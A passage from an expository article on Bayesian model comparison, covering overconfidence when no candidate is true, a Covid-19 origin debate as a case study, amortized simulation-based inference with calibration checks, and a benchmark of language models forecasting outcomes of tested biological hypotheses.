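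More data doesn't remove the dependence. In each row below, the number of heads is two standard deviations above half, enough to reject a fair coin at roughly the 5% level in an ordinary significance test.

| Tosses | Heads | Bayes factor for the fair coin against a bias spread over 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 10.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 108 |

Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. With a million tosses, 50.1% heads is surprising for a fair coin, but it is much more surprising for a coin whose bias could have been anything, because almost all biases between 0 and 1 predict something far from 50.1%. The significance test uses only the fair coin's predictions, whereas the Bayes factor compares them with those of a specific alternative. Someone who suspected a very small bias before seeing the data should concentrate the prior near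 0.5, and might then find that the same data favor the bias.

Fong and Holmes show the problem in a simulation. They generated 100 data points from a straight line plus noise and compared a constant, a line and a parabola. With a prior variance of 0.1 on the coefficients, the marginal likelihood favored the line over the constant by about 26 to 1. With a variance of 10,000, it favored the constant by about 7 to 1 on the same data, even though the line was correct. The predictive reading explains the reversal, because the earliest forecasts rest almost entirely on the prior, and a vague prior makes them very poor. According to Fong and Holmes, a tenth of the terms in the total come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data.

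Their remedy is to let each model train on some of the data before scoring starts. When the models first trained on half of the data, the line beat the constant by nearly the same margin under every prior they tried. However, this score no longer equals the log marginal likelihood, so it doesn't convert prior odds into posterior odds. It shows which explanation predicts better after some training, and the analyst must choose how much training to allow. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty*, a 2019 review, raises the same underlying doubt, calling it a bit odd to count a test in which all the data are hidden.

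### When every candidate is false

If none of the listed explanations is true, one might hope for an undecided result, but often the probability of one candidate approaches 1.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an analyst considers only two explanations, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. Both are wrong by the same amount. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the total change in the odds depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. As the tosses accumulate, the share of heads approaches one half, but the typical size of this difference grows in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses.

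| Tosses of a fair coin | Chance that one of the two false explanations has a posterior above 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

Which of the two explanations it will be is random. If the true probability of heads is 0.501, the explanation that sets it at 0.6 is slightly less wrong, and its posterior will eventually approach 1. But after 10,000 tosses there is still a 38% chance that the worse explanation has a posterior above 0.99, and that chance falls to 2% only after about a million tosses. Between those two points, the analyst is likely to be nearly certain of one explanation, with a substantial chance that it is the worse one.

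This behavior may explain a long-standing puzzle in evolutionary biology. Bayesian comparisons of evolutionary trees, which show how species descend from common ancestors, often give one tree a probability close to 100%, even when that tree is clearly wrong. These comparisons use simplified models of genetic change, so large data sets may push them toward certainty much as the tosses do.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found similar problems in economics and brain imaging. In economics, they studied a well-known model of seven economic time series by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, who had compared it with eight variants. On the original data, one variant had a probability of 0.99 and the base model had 0.01, but Smets and Wouters continued to use the base model. Oelrich and colleagues then made 1,000 artificial data sets by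 resampling blocks of the original series. In 35% of them, some model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models reached that level across the data sets.

The brain-imaging study tested which of three regions first receives the signal when people listen to intelligible speech. Its data gave one region a probability of 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, a noticeable share of the samples conclusively supported a different region, and few samples were inconclusive.

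Such reversals should be rare if one of the candidates is true. When the data come from the true explanation, the chance that they favor a given false one by 100 to 1 or more is at most 1 in 100, because the Bayes factor for the false explanation over the true one averages exactly 1 across such data. Resampled data only approximate new data, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to these experiments. But frequent conclusive reversals are still a reason to suspect that the true explanation is missing from the list.

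Oelrich and colleagues also worked out where the instability comes from when the candidates are two linear regressions. Let σ² be the noise variance that both models assume, and r the ratio of the real noise variance to σ². Then

variance of the log Bayes factor = r × D² / σ² + r² × F / 2

where D is the distance between the best predictions the two models can make, and F measures the flexibility that they don't share. Two very different models therefore give an unstable comparison, as do flexible models with little in common. If the models assume only half the real noise variance, r is 2, which doubles the first term and quadruples the second. This makes a short list of sharply contrasting explanations especially risky, and public controversies tend to produce lists of that kind.

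### Remedies and their costs

A Bayes factor is a relative measure, so it can't show that all the candidate models are bad. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) makes this point about its own method, which trains a neural network to compare models.

An obvious response is to add "none of these" to the list. This works well if someone can say what that option predicts. In the coin example, an analyst could add an unknown bias between 0 and 1 as a third explanation. If 10,000 tosses gave 5,060 heads, this explanation would beat 0.6 by a factor of more than 10⁷⁰, even though 0.6 would have looked certain when compared only with 0.4. The machine example is harder because, although adding an unlisted fault prevents false certainty, the engineer has to guess how likely an alarm would be under a fault that nobody has described. If the engineer gives the unlisted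 fault a prior of 0.1 and scales down the others, its probability after an alarm could be anything from 0 to 0.21, depending on that guess.

Stacking combines the candidates' forecasts, using the weights that predict held-out data best, rather than trying to find the true explanation. For the fair coin, giving equal weights to 0.4 and 0.6 produces the correct forecast of 0.5, while the Bayesian posterior settles near one of the two wrong forecasts. Oelrich and colleagues note that stacking need not concentrate on one model as the data grow, and they suggest studying whether it is overconfident in the same way. But the weights are not probabilities of explanations, which an owner needs when deciding which part to replace. A weight of one half for 0.4, for example, doesn't mean that the coin has a 50% chance of having that bias.

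A third approach, which Schmitt and colleagues call meta-uncertainty, assesses how far the model probabilities themselves can be trusted. According to *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025), their framework judges whether a comparison would replicate by combining the ordinary model probabilities with simulations from the candidates and predictions based on the observed data. In the coin example, if the probability of heads were 0.6, 10,000 tosses would typically produce about 2,000 more heads than tails. A surplus of only 120 still makes the posterior for 0.6 practically 1, but simulations would show that neither candidate produces data like this. Repeated simulation and fitting take a lot of computing, which trained networks can reduce. *A Deep Learning Method* calls the framework promising for detecting that no candidate fits, but says that its reliability for this purpose needs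 more research.

Researchers can also compare simulated and inferred results directly. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* did this for a family tree of horseflies. The parameter estimates passed a calibration test, so the calculation was sound. But trees simulated from the fitted model had a slightly different pattern of branch lengths from the inferred trees, so the assumed model of how trees grow was not quite right. Such a discrepancy reveals a problem but doesn't provide a better explanation or a new probability.

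### The origin of Covid-19

The origin of Covid-19 raises all of these difficulties. The main explanations are natural zoonosis, in which the virus passed to people from an infected animal, and a research-related accident. Much of the early evidence points to the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold wild animals. But the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a major center of coronavirus research, is in the same city.

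Saar Wilf, an entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to apply Bayes' rule to disputed questions, and its analysis favored a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19. He bet $100,000 on that conclusion against Peter Miller, a programmer who had studied the subject as a hobby. They argued in three long sessions before two judges, a applied mathematician and someone with a background in microbiology. Both judges decided in favor of zoonosis in early 2024. Scott Alexander reviewed the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and compared six numerical analyses by the two debaters, the two judges, another viewer and himself. The analyses' final odds spanned 23 orders of magnitude.

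That figure exaggerates the disagreement. Miller had shown a slide that multiplied the probabilities of some twenty improbable steps to get odds of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ for a leak, and Alexander later wrote in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had not meant it seriously. Without Miller's estimate, the others spanned about seven orders of magnitude. Without Miller's or Wilf's, they differed by a factor of about 50, and all favored zoonosis. A factor of 50 is still enough to turn a probability of 20% into 93%.

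Much of the gap came from one piece of evidence, that the first known cases clustered at the market. Miller and Wilf had the same map of cases but disagreed about the market's comparison class. Miller reasoned that about 1 in 10,000 Wuhan residents worked there, so an outbreak that began in a laboratory had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there. Wilf replied that the market was busy, that many of the same people returned daily, and that early clusters had also formed at other seafood markets. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. They also disagreed about how likely a market cluster was under zoonosis, since Wilf argued that earlier spillovers had mostly happened elsewhere.

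| Whose assumptions | Chance of a market cluster if zoonosis | Chance if laboratory leak | Bayes factor for zoonosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | near 1 | 0.0001 | about 10,000 |
| Alexander, after a first correction | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 2,500 |
| Wilf, at his stated limits | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 |

Alexander then divided his figure by another five, to 500, in case Wilf was right. Wilf lowered his own figure because there was no direct evidence of infected animals at the market, and he considered the cluster negligible evidence. The location of the outbreak, which was evidence for the other side, was also hard to weigh. Wuhan has about 1.5% of the people in the region whom Alexander counted as exposed to such viruses, but Miller wanted to use 5–10% because the city is a center of trade.

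Dependent evidence was a second source of disagreement. Bayes factors can be multiplied only if each one takes into account the evidence already counted. The virus has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human airways and is absent in its known close relatives. If engineers would have had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the site's unusual sequence and a 1 in 20 chance of adding the extra building block in front of it, multiplying these gives 1 in 200. Alexander points out that this ignores the possibility that scientists who make one odd choice are more likely to make another, perhaps because they are testing odd designs. If the second choice had a probability of one half given the first, the combined figure would be 1 in 20. The same problem arises with the sticking alarm sensor. If the second alarm only copies the first, the two together favor fault C over fault A by 4 to 1, not 16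 to 1.

Wilf also argued that nobody should take a figure like 1 in 10,000 at face value, because the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Miller's reasoning fails, in which case the market would have had a 10% chance of producing the first cluster. The overall probability is then 0.0011, eleven times Miller's figure. Wilf had applied this caution to his own side, claiming a factor of only 20 for the furin site although he thought he could have argued for a million. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he complains that the judges in effect averaged his moderated numbers with Miller's extreme ones. Mixing adjusted and unadjusted factors is a real flaw, but it doesn't mean the verdict was wrong. Both judges said they had relied mainly on ordinary reasoning about the evidence, and one doubted that the calculation was appropriate at all. Alexander's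 first calculation gave zoonosis a probability of 99.999% because of errors. The corrected calculation gave 95%, while his own belief stayed at about 90% throughout.

In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman disputes Alexander's use of Bayes' rule, and Weissman's own Bayesian analysis favors a laboratory leak. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, discusses an analysis by the economist Andrew Levin, who split the Bayes factor into four components. Levin compared the leak of a "chimera virus" with infection by a natural virus from a wild mammal. This comparison leaves out the possibility that a laboratory worker caught a natural virus, which other analysts count as a research accident. Two analysts can therefore both give odds for a laboratory leak while comparing different explanations.

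The predictive-score identity suggests a better test, in which each side states probabilities for findings before anyone makes them. The participants in the debate mostly assigned likelihoods to evidence they already knew instead. During the debate, Miller said that new findings had repeatedly surprised the other side. Afterwards, Wilf and his colleague Yuri Deigin said that all the new evidence favored their side. Alexander disregarded both claims because people tend to think new evidence supports the view they already hold.

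Surveys avoid the multiplication by asking for the final probability. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), 54 forecasters with strong records on other questions gave zoonosis 74% on average, a research accident 25% and everything else 1%. Ten of them thought an accident the most likely cause. The group was still split into two camps after ten weeks and more than 750 comments, so few members held the average view. Most roughly agreed on how often viruses jump from animals to people, which informs the prior. They disagreed most often about a likelihood, because some took the Chinese authorities' secrecy as a sign that they were covering up an accident, while others thought such a government would react that way to any crisis.

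Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts from 47 countries. On average, the experts gave zoonosis a probability of 77% and an accident 21%. The median for zoonosis was 90%. One expert in five gave at least a 50% chance to an origin other than zoonosis. Only 15% of those invited completed the survey, and it excluded China and other countries rated "not free" to protect respondents. The two surveys agree closely, but they are not independent evidence about the virus, because their respondents could draw on the same studies. The forecasters had also considered Rootclaim's account of the debate. No one can yet score either group's answers. The forecasters earned their records on questions with known outcomes, and they may not be as accurate on this one.

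The forecasting site Metaculus used a substitute question that it could score. In 2021, it asked whether a majority of US Intelligence Community organizations would support a laboratory leak over a natural origin by 2025. The question resolved as "No" on January 1, 2025, with a final forecast of 1%. That was an excellent forecast of what the agencies would conclude, but it did not require a belief about the cause, just as forecasting the technician's verdict on the machine did not.

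Official bodies still disagree. Later that January the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with "low confidence". Fortune (2025) reported that the judgment was not based on new intelligence. In June 2025 an expert group of the World Health Organization called zoonosis the best supported hypothesis, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2025). ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025) reported that the group had not received the data it needed to evaluate a laboratory accident. The group's conclusion therefore rests on evidence that bears much more on one explanation than on the other. The US government's page *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as established.

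The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reported that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released internal documents and accused Anthony Fauci, a former senior health official, of steering the agencies away from the leak theory. The White House renewed its case against him in July, according to Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026). If the accusation is correct, the agencies' earlier reluctance to endorse a leak is weaker evidence for zoonosis than it seemed. But such steering would not by itself make a leak much more probable, because officials might discourage an inquiry whatever the origin was.

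Good Judgment's forecasters named findings that would change their minds. An ancestor of the virus or a definitive animal host would support zoonosis, and records of Chinese researchers ordering DNA that unequivocally matched the virus would support a leak. Each finding would be far more probable under one explanation than the other, so the choice of reference class would matter much less.

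## Training where the true explanation is known

Scoring a probability for fault C requires knowing which fault the machine had. A programmer who simulates machines knows this because she picks each fault herself. Scientists also learn whether some of their hypotheses are true when an experiment tests them. In both cases, developers can train a model on explanations with an ordinary strictly proper score. They want to use the trained model on explanations that nobody will ever check, so the usefulness of this training depends largely on how well the model's skill transfers to them.

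### Learning a posterior from simulations

Suppose the programmer simulates 100,000 machines. For each one she draws fault A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then draws an alarm or silence using that fault's likelihood. About 41,000 machines sound the alarm, 10,000 with fault A, 15,000 with fault B and 16,000 with fault C. She then trains a neural network that receives only the alarm signal and outputs a probability for each fault. The network's penalty for each machine is −ln of the probability it gave to the fault she drew.

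The network gets the same input from all 41,000 machines, so it has to give them all the same report q. Its average penalty on them is

−0.244 ln q(A) − 0.366 ln q(B) − 0.390 ln q(C)

This is also the expected penalty of a forecaster who believes the exact posterior, and a strictly proper score makes it lowest when q equals that posterior. The penalty is then 1.079, compared with 1.238 for a network that repeats the priors. The gap of 0.158 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a report is from the correct distribution. The same holds for any evidence y:

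average penalty = Σ p(y) × [uncertainty of the exact posterior + divergence of the report from it]

Training can reduce only the divergence, which is zero when the network returns the exact posterior for every y that the simulator can produce.

The programmer never had to give the network the likelihoods or Bayes' rule, because the simulated frequencies contain both. This is useful in sciences where a program can generate realistic data but nobody can write down how probable a given data set is. Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues (2025) state in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* that the result requires a network flexible enough to represent the posterior and a number of simulations that grows without limit.

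The proportions of faults in the simulation also act as the prior. If the programmer simulates the three faults equally often, the network learns to output probabilities of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 after an alarm. An engineer with different priors can adjust these probabilities by multiplying each one by her own prior for that fault, dividing by the simulated prior and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

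*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the general principle, called amortization. Amortized inference does the heavy computation once, in training, and the network then returns an approximate posterior for new data in a single pass, whereas conventional methods run a new long calculation for every data set. In neural posterior estimation, the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as the wear on a sensor, so the network outputs a probability density and its penalty is −ln of the density at the simulated value.

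A network is usually trained for only one model. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) trains one network to handle different models by giving it a description of the model along with the data. The training problems combined three kinds of prior with four kinds of likelihood, and each had up to 16 unknown quantities and 256 observations. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor, and the network then needed about 15 milliseconds per problem. It can output only bell-shaped (Gaussian) posteriors, so its answer is always wrong when the exact posterior has another shape, such as two separate peaks.

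Stefan Radev and colleagues applied the idea to the comparison of whole models in 2021. They simulated data from every candidate model and trained two networks together, as *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* describes. A summary network condenses each data set, and an evidential network turns the summary into a posterior probability for each model. This avoids computing the integral in the marginal likelihood, because each simulation draws new values for the model's unknown quantities and training averages over them. The evidential network can also output an estimate of the uncertainty in its probabilities, but training on a single label per data set cannot properly elicit this second-order estimate. When there are too many explanations to list, a network with one output for each is impractical, so researchers use samplers such as GFlowNets.

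Psychologists have adopted the method. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) used it to compare four models of how people make decisions. A key concern in the paper is whether the network's outputs reflect the underlying probabilities, that is, whether they are calibrated.

### Checking the network on more simulations

More simulations can answer that question, since their true explanations are known too. For continuous quantities, the standard procedure is simulation-based calibration, from *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018):

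1. Draw a value of the unknown quantity from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Give the data to the network and draw L values from the posterior it reports.
3. Count how many of the L values lie below the true one. This count is the rank, and it runs from 0 to L.
4. Repeat with many simulated data sets and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the network's posteriors are exact, every rank is equally likely. Given the data, the simulated value is itself a random draw from the exact posterior, so it and the network's L draws all come from the same distribution.

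The shape of a histogram that is not flat also hints at the error. A hump in the middle means the method overstates its uncertainty, and a U shape means the method understates it, according to *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025). A tilt to one side points to a biased estimate.

Coverage tests check the same property using intervals. As *OneFlowSBI* (2026) explains, a central 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. If a bell-shaped posterior has the right center but only half the right width, its 90% intervals contain the true value 59% of the time. *OneFlowSBI* tested its networks on 1,000 new simulations per task, with 399 posterior draws for each simulation. Coverage was right or nearly right on most tasks, but the network was clearly overconfident on one, where it also had to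 model 92 measurements of pure noise. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) ran 200 repetitions and reports excellent calibration. With 200 repetitions, chance alone moves the measured coverage of a 90% interval by about two percentage points either way, so small errors would go unnoticed.

The basic test has a much larger gap. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the test perfectly, because the true values also come from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák et al., 2022) points out that earlier versions could never detect this, and proposes ranking quantities that depend on both the parameters and the data, especially the likelihood.

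The machine example shows why this works. Suppose a network always reports the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and for each simulated machine we draw a fault from this report and compare it with the true fault. In 16% of machines the drawn fault is C and the true one is not, and in another 16% the reverse holds, so these frequencies don't reveal a problem. But the true fault makes the observed signal more probable than the drawn fault does in 43% of machines, and less probable in only 19%. These two shares would be equal if the network reported exact posteriors, so the imbalance shows that it doesn't.

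When a check fails, the simulations may also help repair the result. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses them to adjust a method's intervals until they are roughly calibrated.

### When real data differ from the simulations

All these checks use data from the simulator, and real data can differ from it in ways that cause two distinct errors. The first occurs when the simulator is wrong. Suppose fault C sets off real alarms with probability 0.4 instead of the simulator's 0.8. After an alarm, the correct posteriors are 0.303, 0.455 and 0.242, so fault B is the most probable, but the network still assigns 0.390 to fault C. The network passes every test above because it has learned the simulator's posterior exactly. This is ordinary misspecification, and using a network does not reduce it.

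The other error occurs only in networks. Training constrains a network's output only for data like those it was trained on, and elsewhere it may return almost anything. In Ko and Domke's network, this error set in abruptly. On problems of the kind used in training, its 90% intervals contained 87.5% of the true values. Coverage was 91% on problems with up to 400 observations, somewhat beyond the training limit of 256, but only 57% on problems with up to 1,024. If the intervals were still centered correctly, they were about half as wide as they should have been. The researchers could measure this because they had also simulated the larger problems. A user with one large real data set would have received the same narrow intervals and no warning.

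If the answers to some real cases are known, one can check for both errors together. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) did this on an artificial task with a deliberately wrong simulator. A network trained only on simulations failed the rank test on held-out calibration data. Methods that also learned from 1,000 calibration cases with known answers came close to passing it. This remedy is unavailable when the true causes are never observed, because it needs cases with known answers.

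Model comparison suffers especially, as Kucharský and colleagues point out. It requires accurate numbers even for the candidates that fit badly, and those are the candidates whose simulations look least like the real data. Their remedy is a training signal that doesn't use the true explanation. Take a real machine whose alarm has sounded and whose fault is unknown. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as

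P(alarm) = P(fault) × P(alarm | fault) / P(fault | alarm)

and the right side must come out the same whichever fault one puts in.

| Fault | Prior × likelihood | Exact posterior | Implied P(alarm) | Wrong report | Implied P(alarm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.244 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.366 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.390 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The self-consistency penalty is the variance of the logarithms of the implied values, which is 0 for the exact posterior and 0.76 for the wrong report. Developers add it to the usual penalty on simulations. Because it needs no labels, they can also use it to train the network on real data, where the network will be used. The penalty corrects only errors in calculating the posterior from the assumed likelihoods. If the true likelihood for fault C is 0.4 but everyone believes it is 0.8, the report of 0.390 still gets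 a penalty of 0.

The penalty is strictly proper only when the likelihood is known. If a second network has to learn the likelihood, the two networks can become consistent with each other but wrong. Kucharský and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to only one of the two networks. They tried it with four kinds of amortized comparison.

| What the networks learn | Likelihood formula needed? | Effect of self-consistency training |
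|---|---|---|
| Each model's posterior over its unknown quantities | Yes | Large gains, mostly near the added data |
| That posterior and the likelihood | No | Helped in some settings, little effect in others |
| The model probabilities directly, as Radev and colleagues did | No | Made the estimates worse |
| Each model's marginal likelihood | No | Improved poor estimates, but large errors remained |

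The first experiment compared two models of ten-dimensional data, one centered on −2 and the other on +2, and tested them on data centered anywhere from −10 to 10. Without the new penalty, posterior networks gave extremely inaccurate Bayes factors, because every data set was unlike the data from at least one of the models. As few as 16 extra data sets centered on −6, which neither model fits, improved the results for data centered between −10 and −2. The direct classifier was the most accurate method without the penalty, because it was trained on simulations from both models.

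The second experiment compared four similar forecasting models on air travel from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. The real data resembled the simulations from all four models, and the posterior networks were already fairly accurate. In the third experiment, 17 people decided whether strings of letters were words, under instructions to be either fast or accurate. Only one of the two models let the amount of evidence people required vary with the instructions. The classifier correctly gave that model a probability near 1 on the real data, but its Bayes factors were wrong. The posterior networks did best with the penalty but performed poorly on data sets that had not been used for the penalty.

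Kucharský and colleagues recommend posterior networks with self-consistency training when the likelihood is known, and the plain classifier when it is unknown and one of the candidates is true. Many real disputes fall outside this advice because the likelihood is unknown and every candidate may be false. As a more modest precaution, *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026) trains several networks from different starting points and mixes contaminated data into the simulations, and it reports more reliable comparisons.

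### Hypotheses that an experiment has tested

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses true answers from laboratory experiments rather than from a simulated world. The researchers took biological hypotheses that had already been tested, withheld the results, and asked language models how probable it was that each hypothesis had been supported. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for testing, divided equally among three domains: whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a cancer cell line, whether a cancer cell line depends on a gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction. Each hypothesis comes with up to 16 related results, some closely relevant and some not, which the researchers can reveal one at a time.

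One test hypothesis is that the drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included results showing that the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin line. The withheld measurement supported the hypothesis.

A drug hypothesis counts as "supported" if the measured change goes in the stated direction, exceeds a set size and is statistically significant. Any other result counts as not supported, and most of these negatives (67% for drugs, 85% in the other two domains) are inconclusive rather than in the opposite direction. So when a study is too small to detect a real effect, the hypothesis counts as not supported. The models are forecasting a test result, much as the engineer forecasts an alarm, and that result indicates whether the hypothesis is true only as far as the test is reliable.

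Igoe and colleagues tested two frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, in July and August 2026. They also trained three versions of an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they call Ibis0. Two versions write a probability in text, one after reasoning and one without, and were trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and was trained with the logarithmic score. The table gives averages over the three domains. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen supported hypothesis receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Calibration error is the typical gap between a stated probability and the observed frequency.

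| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

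The frontier models rank hypotheses fairly well, but their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5. Their stated probabilities were generally too low. This may be partly because half of the benchmark's hypotheses are supported by design, while in the source data only about 9% of drug measurements are significant and about 10% of pairs of gene and cell line are dependencies. A biologist who expects one hypothesis in ten to hold and sees evidence that multiplies the odds by 5 should answer 0.36, but on this benchmark the right answer would be 0.83 because half of the hypotheses hold. On the genetic associations, which come from a catalog of mostly positive findings, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202, well ahead of the constant answer's 0.25.

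Telling the models to assume a prior of 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their ranking worse. Stretching and shifting each model's probabilities with a formula fitted to other hypotheses with known results worked better. This brought Claude Opus 5's score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6-sol's to 0.206, while the classifier's improved to 0.171. Most of the frontier models' deficit therefore came from how their probabilities were scaled. A few labeled cases can correct this, but untested hypotheses have no labeled cases.

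Two details qualify the classifier's lead. On the drug hypotheses, a simple statistical model given only the numbers, without the names of any gene, drug or cell line, achieved about two thirds of the classifier's improvement over the constant (it scored 0.221 and the classifier scored 0.206). Also, 53% of the withheld genetic associations had appeared in the training data as evidence for other hypotheses, but removing the overlapping cases in all three domains changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005.

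### How far each piece of evidence moves a model

A model could score well by knowing biology and ignoring the evidence. Revealing the evidence piece by piece makes it possible to separate the two. The weight of evidence of a new result is the change it causes in the logarithm of the odds. Igoe and colleagues give it in decibans, a unit introduced by Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

weight = 10 × log₁₀ (odds after / odds before)

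Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10. In the machine example, the alarm raises the odds of fault C against the other two from 0.25 to 0.64, a Bayes factor of 2.56, or 4.1 decibans. Engineers who start with different odds on C would also get 4.1, provided they agreed on how probable A and B are relative to each other.

If a model's updates are the right size, hypotheses it has just raised by 10 decibans should turn out to be supported at ten times the odds of similar hypotheses it left unchanged. The slope β compares the actual outcomes with what the updates implied. A β below 1 means the model overreacted, and every model's β was below 1. The untrained Qwen3 without reasoning had a β of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The classifier had a β of 0.41, which means that when it multiplied the odds by 10, the odds should have risen by a factor of only about 2.6. Ibis0 without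 reasoning had the best value, 0.89, but it left its probability unchanged after 68% of the new results, and β covers only the rest. Random variation in the text models' answers also lowers β, so these models overreact somewhat less than their values suggest.

A model can thus be both underconfident and overreactive if its probabilities start too low and then change too much. The classifier has the best Brier score in the table, but it misjudges the size of individual updates by more than half.

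The order of the evidence was random and should make no difference. The researchers placed the same compelling result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a sequence of ten. When it came first, the classifier's final odds were about 26% higher (1.01 decibans) than when it came later. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly more weight to late evidence.

They also paired a supporting result with an invented one of equal size in the opposite direction, and compared the effect of the pair with the sum of the separate effects. The discrepancy was 7.5 decibans for the untrained Qwen3, 4.2 for the classifier, just under 1 for the other two Ibis0 models, 1.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6-sol. This test is less strict than the one on order, because weights of evidence add up only if the results are independent given the hypothesis, and two contradictory measurements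 may reasonably lead a reader to trust both less.

Finally, Igoe and colleagues used the classifier to choose which result to reveal next, picking the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most. The first choice yielded 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 when they asked a language model to choose and 0.023 for a random choice. This comparison favors their method because the same classifier both guided the choice and measured the information. On a less circular measure, the probability given to the correct answer, the method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.

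### Whether the skill carries over

In the experiment most relevant to explanations that are never tested, the researchers trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third. They split the Brier score into two parts that training can change, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how much the observed frequency differs between hypotheses given high and low probabilities. The last two columns show how much of the improvement from full training remained when the researchers left the domain out.

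| Domain left out | Brier score, untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene dependencies | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Much of the calibration carried over to the new domain, but practically none of the discrimination did. The 10% for drugs is within the margin of error of zero. The classifier separated good hypotheses from bad ones about as well as the untrained model had, and it clearly beat a constant prediction of 0.5 only for gene dependencies.

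Even the transfer of calibration may not show that the model learned anything about evidence. All three domains are balanced, so a model that learned from two of them to give answers averaging one half would look better calibrated in the third, a possibility that Igoe and colleagues raise. In a field where one hypothesis in ten is true, the same habit would do harm, because always answering 0.5 still scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.09 for always answering 0.1. Nobody knows what share of never-tested explanations is true, so we can't tell a model which average to aim for.

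A plausible cause of the failure of discrimination is that the fully trained classifier already gave the correct answer for genetic associations an average probability of 0.73 before seeing any evidence. Igoe and colleagues attribute this to neighboring variants, which carry nearly the same information because people tend to inherit them together. What the classifier learned from these variants is useful only within one catalog of genes.

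Discrimination might still transfer, since the experiment involved only one model family at one size and two training domains at a time. The frontier models reached an AUROC of about 0.75 without training on the benchmark, so broad training on text does provide some ability to tell good hypotheses from bad. Training on hundreds of kinds of tested hypotheses might improve that ability, and one could check by holding out whole kinds, as Igoe and colleagues did. But a held-out domain is an easier case than an explanation nobody can test, because its hypotheses have the same format and balance as the training data, and somebody thought each one was worth testing and could be settled by an experiment.

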